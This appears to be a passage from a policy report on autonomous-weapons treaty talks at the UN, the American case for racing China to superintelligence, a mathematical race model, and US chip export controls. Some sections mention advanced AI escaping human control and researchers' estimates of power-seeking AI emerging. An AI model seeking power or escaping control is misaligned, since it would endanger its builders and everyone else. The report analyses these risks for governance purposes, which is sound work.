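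Armies have used AI-assisted weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to the Reuters report *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026). Activists say armed drones have struck targets entirely on their own in a few conflicts, though *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) adds that no widespread rollout has followed.

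Campaigners for a treaty mostly speak for people in war, such as civilians whom a machine might mistake for fighters. Some go further, with Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups treating the matter as existential, according to ABC News. Edwards reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The governments that oppose a treaty talk about military needs and existing laws of war.

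### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The 1980 convention is a framework with five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol.

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. It first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled because some governments had not paid their dues.

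In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which required any army to change anything. They confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, since nobody can hold a machine to account.

The group's later progress appears mainly in the wording of its instructions. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed document, from a treaty to a list of advice, so the 2023 wording let governments draft a text before deciding whether it would be binding.

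The experts finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, governments reviewed the result at a meeting to prepare the convention's Seventh Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech recognition, contains their statements. The experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, describes these weapons as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The final text also requires human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

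Brazil's delegate said the final draft left out the reliability and predictability of the weapons and the need to trace how people used them, which every previous draft had mentioned. Its language on prohibitions was also weaker. Austria blamed a few delegations, which it did not name, for introducing fundamental changes at the last minute.

### One objection is enough

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal without persuading the others.

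Russia has repeatedly objected to procedure. In November 2024 the annual meeting was held informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, as Varella explains in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, because its president had taken the job on condition that the meeting be short. Delegates skipped the general debate.

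The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the parties banned blinding lasers under it in 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing one. The United States, Russia and China all joined that ban. Blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful, like the biological weapons banned in 1972. Armies did find anti-personnel mines useful, and in 1996 the parties failed to agree on a full ban. Canada and others then negotiated one outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it.

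The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more clearly what governments want, but its resolutions are only recommendations. The table lists the votes in the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | What states requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | A UN report on governments' views |
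| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | A finished set of elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Negotiations on an instrument |

The quoted words come from Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, as Magnus Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

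The 163 votes overstate support for a binding treaty, because the resolution called only for "an instrument". Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that want a binding treaty. Of the parties at the November conference, it counted 98, still about three quarters, that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

### What the governments want

The United States prefers guidelines to binding rules and says that international law already governs warfare. In September its delegate asked for more sessions each year, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. Before the November conference it proposed five years of talks towards a nonbinding agreement. This would be a serious programme of work, but it would not create new obligations for any government.

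Russia's delegate said in September that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also sees "big advantages" in the weapons and says they could reduce the harm done in war. An accurate machine might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier, but Russia's claim would be easier to credit if it had not resisted wording that would help outsiders check. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which both countries objected to references to human control.

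China's position sounds more favourable to a ban than it is. In 2018 it said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, and it submitted a paper listing five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- they carry enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
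- they kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what humans expect.

In 2022 China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and contrasted them with "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, which is the natural reading, hardly any weapon qualifies. The drone hunting for tanks would be acceptable as long as its operator could call it back. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, and no general would want a weapon that cannot be switched off. China could therefore accept a ban on its own terms and give up almost nothing.

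China joined the consensus on the broader description in September 2026, but that description defines the subject of the talks without specifying which weapons states would prohibit. China's delegate at the September meeting said only that China wanted rules to continue developing and a "mutually acceptable mandate".

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a treaty. In October 2026 they proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Most treaty supporters favour a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

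Delegates have also argued about scope. In 2025 they disagreed over keeping the word "lethal", which would leave some autonomous weapons unregulated, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

Singapore shares the treaty supporters' hope for binding rules, but its delegate said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using the weapons.

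### The decision of 21 November 2026

When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee proposed that governments negotiate a binding protocol over two years, with 15 days of meetings each year. Britain, France and Germany suggested leaving its legal status open.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the Peruvian text changed over the week. A clear majority backed it early on. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, marking them as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the text became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. After midnight it became an instrument with both binding and nonbinding elements.

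At around two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The conference ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

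The experts therefore have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. The parties will decide this only after the drafting is over, and any party can block the decision too.

Løvold calls this a setback and advises serious states to go elsewhere. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, calls it a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass might be half full or half empty. The parties' instructions for the talks did advance, from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. The United States got two years of talks instead of five, and the text may still become binding, which it did not want. But of the five levels of coordination, the talks have reached a shared description of the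 problem, a good deal of exchanged information and some voluntary principles. They have not produced binding rules, and they have barely discussed verification.

### The declarations on military AI

A separate series of summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, aimed for agreements that are easier to reach. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including planning and intelligence, and produce only voluntary declarations. A government that disagrees can decline to sign without blocking the others.

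The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 countries endorsed its call to action, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". The United States signed, but China, which sent a delegation, did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China declined.

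The great powers have also drawn back from voluntary commitments, which no state could veto. Part of the reason may be that the texts became more specific. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves while adversaries went ahead. Ukraine's signature suggests that even a country at war can accept such principles, at least when they are not binding.

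### Why the great powers held back

Guo and Zhang's explanation, that governments fail to coordinate because they mean different things by the same words, does not fit this case well. The parties agreed on what an autonomous weapon is in September 2026, but eleven weeks later Russia still would not negotiate about such weapons.

The security dilemma is a better explanation. Whether a drone needs human approval before it fires can depend on a software setting, which an inspector could not see and the owner could change after the inspection. A government that accepted a ban could not reliably check whether its rivals were complying. However, the American and Russian delegates did not base their objections on the risk of cheating. They said that existing law was enough, and Russia argued that the weapons were beneficial. It seems at least possible that both governments would prefer having autonomous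 weapons to a world where nobody had them. If so, better inspection would not bring them to an agreement, just as it would not have persuaded Stalin in 1946.

The American votes give Sears's theory some support, but it would be easy to make too much of them. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, though the balance of power had hardly shifted.

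 The resolutions had also become more demanding over those years, and the Biden administration had opposed a binding treaty too.

The theory also concerns people inside a government who gain from a weapon, and the evidence for this part is more concrete. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. This does not prove that the United States will let machines choose targets unsupervised, since people remotely pilot many military drones. But the command's budget and purpose will depend on these systems, and its officers will presumably have views on any limits that the experts in Geneva propose.

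### Does the case bear on advanced AI?

There is a good argument that great powers unwilling to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons will not accept much more demanding ones on AI that might someday escape control. The states that would have to accept limits on advanced AI include the ones that resisted limits in Geneva, and general-purpose AI also has military uses. Treaty supporters in Geneva asked for comparatively little. Nobody proposed to stop AI research or open company laboratories to inspectors, and public opinion was favourable, with 94 percent of British respondents supporting a treaty in a survey that Løvold cites.

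The text that the experts agreed on in September is more directly discouraging. The references to reliability and predictability were among those removed, and loss of control is partly a problem of predicting what a system will do. The experts did keep a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

The opposing argument is that autonomous drones and advanced AI endanger different people. A government that builds a drone gains an advantage, while the danger falls mostly on the people it is aimed at and those near them. An advanced AI system that escaped human control would endanger its builder too. In the numerical example of the security dilemma, belief in that danger reduced the value of racing and made restraint much easier to choose. Drones don't pose a similar danger to their builders, so a government can refuse to limit them and still want limits on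 advanced AI.

Two of the five features in China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons, that nobody can stop the weapon and that it learns beyond human expectations, come close to describing loss of control. The definition would exclude nearly every existing drone but cover the kind of machine that frightens AI scientists. The United States and China have also affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in bilateral talks, where Russia has no veto.

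Two governments that wanted to limit the largest AI systems would not need the consent of 126 others, as they do in Geneva, at least to begin with. The talks are therefore weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing could agree on if both were frightened. They are much better evidence of what the two governments do when they are not frightened, and of how little a large majority of other countries can do to change their minds. Those countries could still write a treaty without the great powers, as they did with landmines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which never joined it.

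## The American argument for winning a race with China

American diplomats in Geneva opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly by saying that existing law was enough. The usual argument in Washington against limits on advanced AI is that if the United States holds back, China could build the most powerful systems first and use them to dominate everyone else. This argument is about protecting the United States, sometimes together with other democracies, from a rival government, and AI is mostly the prize rather than the threat.

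### From a commission's report to government policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. The commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and advised the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. Most of the report dealt with systems for specific military and intelligence tasks, such as finding targets in satellite images.

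In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the argument to superintelligence in his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, would arrive by 2027. Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the program's stated purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

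Donald Trump's second administration adopted the language of the race but left private companies to build the technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership. The plan also recommended research into making AI systems easier to understand and control. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to shield AI companies from differing state laws. In another order, published in the Federal Register (2026) in June, he promised a cybersecurity effort to strengthen "our global AI dominance" and protect American inventions from theft by adversaries.

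The national framing mostly served to justify fewer rules rather than extraordinary measures. A president can drop a regulation without emergency powers or a huge budget, which may be why this version of the argument got further than the call for a crash programme.

### The case for a lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of the race argument under the name "dominance doctrine". The argument starts with AI taking over AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on the speed of human researchers, and whoever had the best AI could improve it fastest. A small lead would grow by itself until nobody could catch up. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be decisive.

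The leader could then use its AI for military research. Supporters of the doctrine expect this research to produce new biological weapons, swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. A country with all of these could disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. Supporters call this position decisive strategic advantage.

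If one country is going to have that much power, it matters a great deal which one. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because its rulers could watch and manipulate the whole population. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Aschenbrenner also has an argument for people who fear AI more than they fear China. A healthy lead, he writes, would give the United States "room to maneuver", because it could "cash in" part of the lead to make its AI safe. A lead of one or two years would allow perhaps six extra months of safety research at the critical moment, while a lead of one or two months would allow almost none. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence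 and stay out of China's affairs if China accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to agree because it would know it had lost the race.

This argument is better than the slogans about winning because it accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and ends in an international agreement. AI doing AI research also looks more realistic than it did in 2024, since coding agents now do much of the engineering at AI companies. But, as Amadori and colleagues emphasize, the doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Aschenbrenner was confident that researchers could solve this problem with the extra months, but if he was wrong, a lead would only determine which country lost control first.

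### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety competitors would sacrifice to win. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

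A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is the probability that its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses the level at which the follower is indifferent:

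*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader simply takes full precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader takes full precautions and there is no disaster. The technology is equally dangerous in all three cases, which differ only in how much the teams mind losing to each other.

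Whether people see AI as a matter for nations or for humanity affects *e*. Americans who believe that even a safe Chinese superintelligence would mean permanent tyranny have an *e* close to 1. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). People who see a runaway AI as the common enemy have a lower *e*, because they would much rather lose the race than have a disaster.

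In the earlier example of the security dilemma, believing that AI was dangerous made restraint much easier to choose. Here, both teams know exactly how dangerous their AI is and can still end up with an 80 percent chance of disaster, because each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. A government could therefore believe every warning about loss of control and keep racing.

Aschenbrenner's argument also has a place in the model, because a larger lead makes the winner safer. The probability of disaster depends on both quantities:

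| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The risk depends on the ratio of the American lead to the enmity between the two countries, so a national campaign to beat China that doubled both would leave the risk unchanged. Such a campaign would almost certainly increase enmity, but it would increase the lead only if China did not speed up in response.

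Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary at random. For two teams with maximum enmity, and with capability and risk-taking equally important, their formulas give a disaster probability of two thirds if each team knows how capable both are, and one half if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. Openness may therefore make the race more dangerous, although the researchers add that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement would need. With five teams instead of two, and capabilities public, the probability rises from two thirds to 83 percent. That gives some support to a single national project, because merging American companies would reduce the number of competitors.

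The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other and knows how safe its own AI is. Each team's capability is fixed, so a government cannot spend money to extend its lead. The leader also uses as much of its lead on safety as the follower's threat allows, whereas a real government that was unsure of its lead would probably keep some in reserve. In practice, company managers make many of the safety decisions, and their closest rival may be another American company.

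Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. When the companies race, the advance takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all three, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and adjusted the model to reproduce the racing speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. The comparison is still useful because the companies race without any Chinese competitor. If that is right, beating China would not by itself give American companies a reason to slow down.

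*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt both competitors no matter which of them caused it. When a competitor compares going first with letting the rival go first, the harm from a disaster counts equally against both options and cancels out. Even a terrible disaster therefore gives neither competitor a reason to wait. This reasoning holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless, which opponents of racing dispute.

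### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers. One is that it might lose, because at most one side can win and spies could wipe out a lead by stealing the winner's work.

Another danger is war. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might think itself stronger and refuse to back down in a crisis. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack its data centres first, even if the rival had nuclear weapons. Tension would also increase over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues admit there are reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. But the same disbelief would lead them to neglect the third danger,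 loss of control.

A race leaves developers less time to learn how to control their systems and gives governments more reason to keep secrets from one another. The least careful competitor may win. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That result makes a policy of ignoring the danger look reckless, although it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

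They also raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety. China might attack before the United States could finish, or refuse the deal afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States as easily as one abroad. The plan also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. The last objection seems the most damaging, because a president who had won the race by ignoring warnings would have little reason to start listening to them afterwards.

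In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning. They add that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country can't treat its opponent's behaviour as fixed.

American restraint can be the better choice if it makes Chinese restraint more likely, even in the hopeless version of the earlier numerical example, where racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4, racing together 2, and restraint while the other races 0. Suppose China shows restraint with probability 0.8 if the United States does, but only 0.2 if the United States races. American restraint is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.6. But restraint can influence China only if China can see it and responds before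 the race is over.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over all others, a rival has a strong reason to prevent that country from getting it, by force if necessary. Losing control of a system that powerful would also be catastrophic. They conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too.

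Supporters of racing can reply that the belief that China is not trying to win is based largely on what it says and does in public, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, and that this would not reveal a secret programme. If China is likely to build superintelligence anyway and to take fewer precautions, an American victory could reduce the danger to everyone. Even if a race is dangerous, critics still have to show that there is a workable alternative, in which China would accept limits and others could check whether it was keeping to them.

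These answers are strongest against the proposal that one country stop alone, and much weaker against measures that would help whichever country is ahead. Rendall and colleagues recommend one such measure, joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if proposals for limits fail. The research would make the first country to build advanced AI more likely to know how to keep control of it.

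### Who gains from talk of a race

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht responds to two works that treated securitization as almost inevitable, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Aschenbrenner's earlier essay. Leicht uses the term more narrowly than Wæver, to mean the transfer of decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the national security establishment. Leicht argues that such predictions help bring the transfer about, because researchers and campaigners who expect the Pentagon to take charge start rewriting their proposals to suit it.

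Many of the people who make the prediction would benefit if it came true. A leading AI company that becomes a defence contractor is hard for a newcomer to displace. When Wang and his co-authors published their strategy, he was running Scale AI, which had just won a defence contract. Leicht also suspects that some safety advocates talk about national security because Republicans are more willing to regulate a weapon than a commercial product. Others may talk about national security as shorthand for the claim that AI will be very important.

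Leicht also objects that the transfer could let officials dismiss outside experts by saying that they had not seen the secret evidence, and that the public would lose its say in important decisions. The transfer would be very hard to undo once companies and officials had built their businesses and careers around military AI. Leicht doubts that the military would make AI safer, since overt government involvement could turn a commercial race into an arms race.

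When Leicht wrote in 2025, the American military's dealings with AI companies were small. When Trump announced Stargate, a plan for 500 billion dollars of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian benefits. By contrast, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on the military's classified networks. This fits Leicht's prediction but does not prove the explanation, because the systems also became far more capable in the meantime and the military would probably have wanted them anyway.

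The race argument also helps companies oppose regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They write that much of the lobbying that invokes China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. Politicians know less about AI than the companies do and have few ways to check a warning that a new rule would let China win.

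Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, has taken this criticism furthest. *When the Chips Are Down*, which he and three colleagues released in April 2026, describes technology companies as "power brokers" in the race between the two countries. In an earlier essay he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about motives and accept that some of the people who tell this story believe it.

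The companies' interests do not make the argument false. Those interests also conflict with one another and with the government's. AI developers benefit if fear of China keeps regulators away, but a real Manhattan Project might take away their independence. Chip makers want to sell to China, and the government has let Nvidia ship some powerful chips there, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Lobbying probably explains the form of American policy better than it explains the fear behind it. Policies that suited the companies, such as lighter regulation and military contracts, went ahead, and the companies kept control of the technology.

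For Sears's theory, this is fairly good evidence that domestic politics matters, because the companies with the most to gain from a race could reach the president directly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the companies' campaign could also do unintended harm, because Chinese leaders' enmity will rise too if they hear every year that the United States means to dominate them with superintelligence.

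### Trump's changes of tone in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). He told people who wanted to slow down that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

Fifteen days later, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. Gan describes the accord as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. The audits could make AI safer if they led companies to put more effort into safety. But in Gan's model, the race would continue at the same speed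 because each company would gain as much as before by getting ahead.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes its assignment to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump added that it would protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. In the announcement, he presented the nation as the party to protect and did not mention a danger to humanity.

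The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) lists the Force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. It will review existing law, consider what Congress might do, and consult companies, consumer groups and faith groups.

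Clayton treats China getting ahead as an emergency, but dangerous AI as something for officials and companies to manage together over time. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, adding that falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries. He compared oversight of AI to the risk models that banks developed with their regulators. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would call the first remark the language of threat and the second the language of risk.

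In early November Trump went a little further and accepted safety rules in principle. According to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

The balance of power between the United States and China can hardly have changed much in those eight weeks, so the security dilemma does not explain the shift. Domestic politics is a more likely cause. The News International reports that Trump promised a task force amid growing concern about the technology, and the midterm elections were approaching. Sears's theory allows for this kind of change, but the change was small. Trump accepted audits and advice, which did not put the United States at a disadvantage in a race, but no limit on how fast American companies could go.

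His condition about China leaves some room for an agreement, because rules that slowed both countries equally would not put the United States behind. Aschenbrenner's plan also ended with rules for both countries, though only after an American victory. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out strict limits even if China accepted the same ones.

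## United States controls on chip exports to China

A strict American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation of AI. The rule is the latest in a series of export controls, begun in October 2022, that limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. Few governments have done anything as forceful about advanced AI. But the controls address the danger from a rival country, and do not limit what American companies can build.

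### Why chips, and how an export licence works

A government that wants to slow another country's AI has little it can withhold. Researchers publish many of their ideas, and software is easy to copy. Chips are easier to control because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them or more, and very few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Almost every step uses American technology, so the United States claims authority over advanced chips wherever they are made.

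The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets performance limits for chips. An exporter that wants to sell a chip above the limit to a Chinese customer must apply for a licence and identify the buyer. Officials review the application under one of two standards. Under a "presumption of denial" they nearly always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they may agree if the exporter meets certain conditions. The US government can therefore allow or block these sales by changing the standard, without changing the list of controlled chips.

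The licence requirement also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Wise, Leonard and Young (2026) explain in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*. The rule dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed it in May 2026 after exporters had begun to doubt it.

Most of the limits use a score called total processing performance. It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

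### Four years of rules and reversals

The Biden administration announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the chip's connections to 400 gigabytes per second, renamed it the A800 and continued selling it to China.

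*Where the Chips Fall*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, faults BIS for relying so heavily on connection speed. It also points out that a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though inefficiently. The controls on chip-making equipment had gaps as well. They were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometre processor made in China.

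In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. It now required a licence for every data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, and for some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370. The H20 was poor for training, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In December 2024 BIS restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory, a component of nearly all advanced AI chips, and added 140 companies and organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

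A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its most ambitious rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This "diffusion rule" would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exemptions for 18 close allies and for small orders. It also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* puts the threshold for these controls at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

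The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. In August Nvidia promised the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than three times the original limit of 4,800.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. Chips scoring below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and a company could ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory also had to test a sample of each batch. Chips made in Taiwan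 therefore passed through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country from Taiwan.

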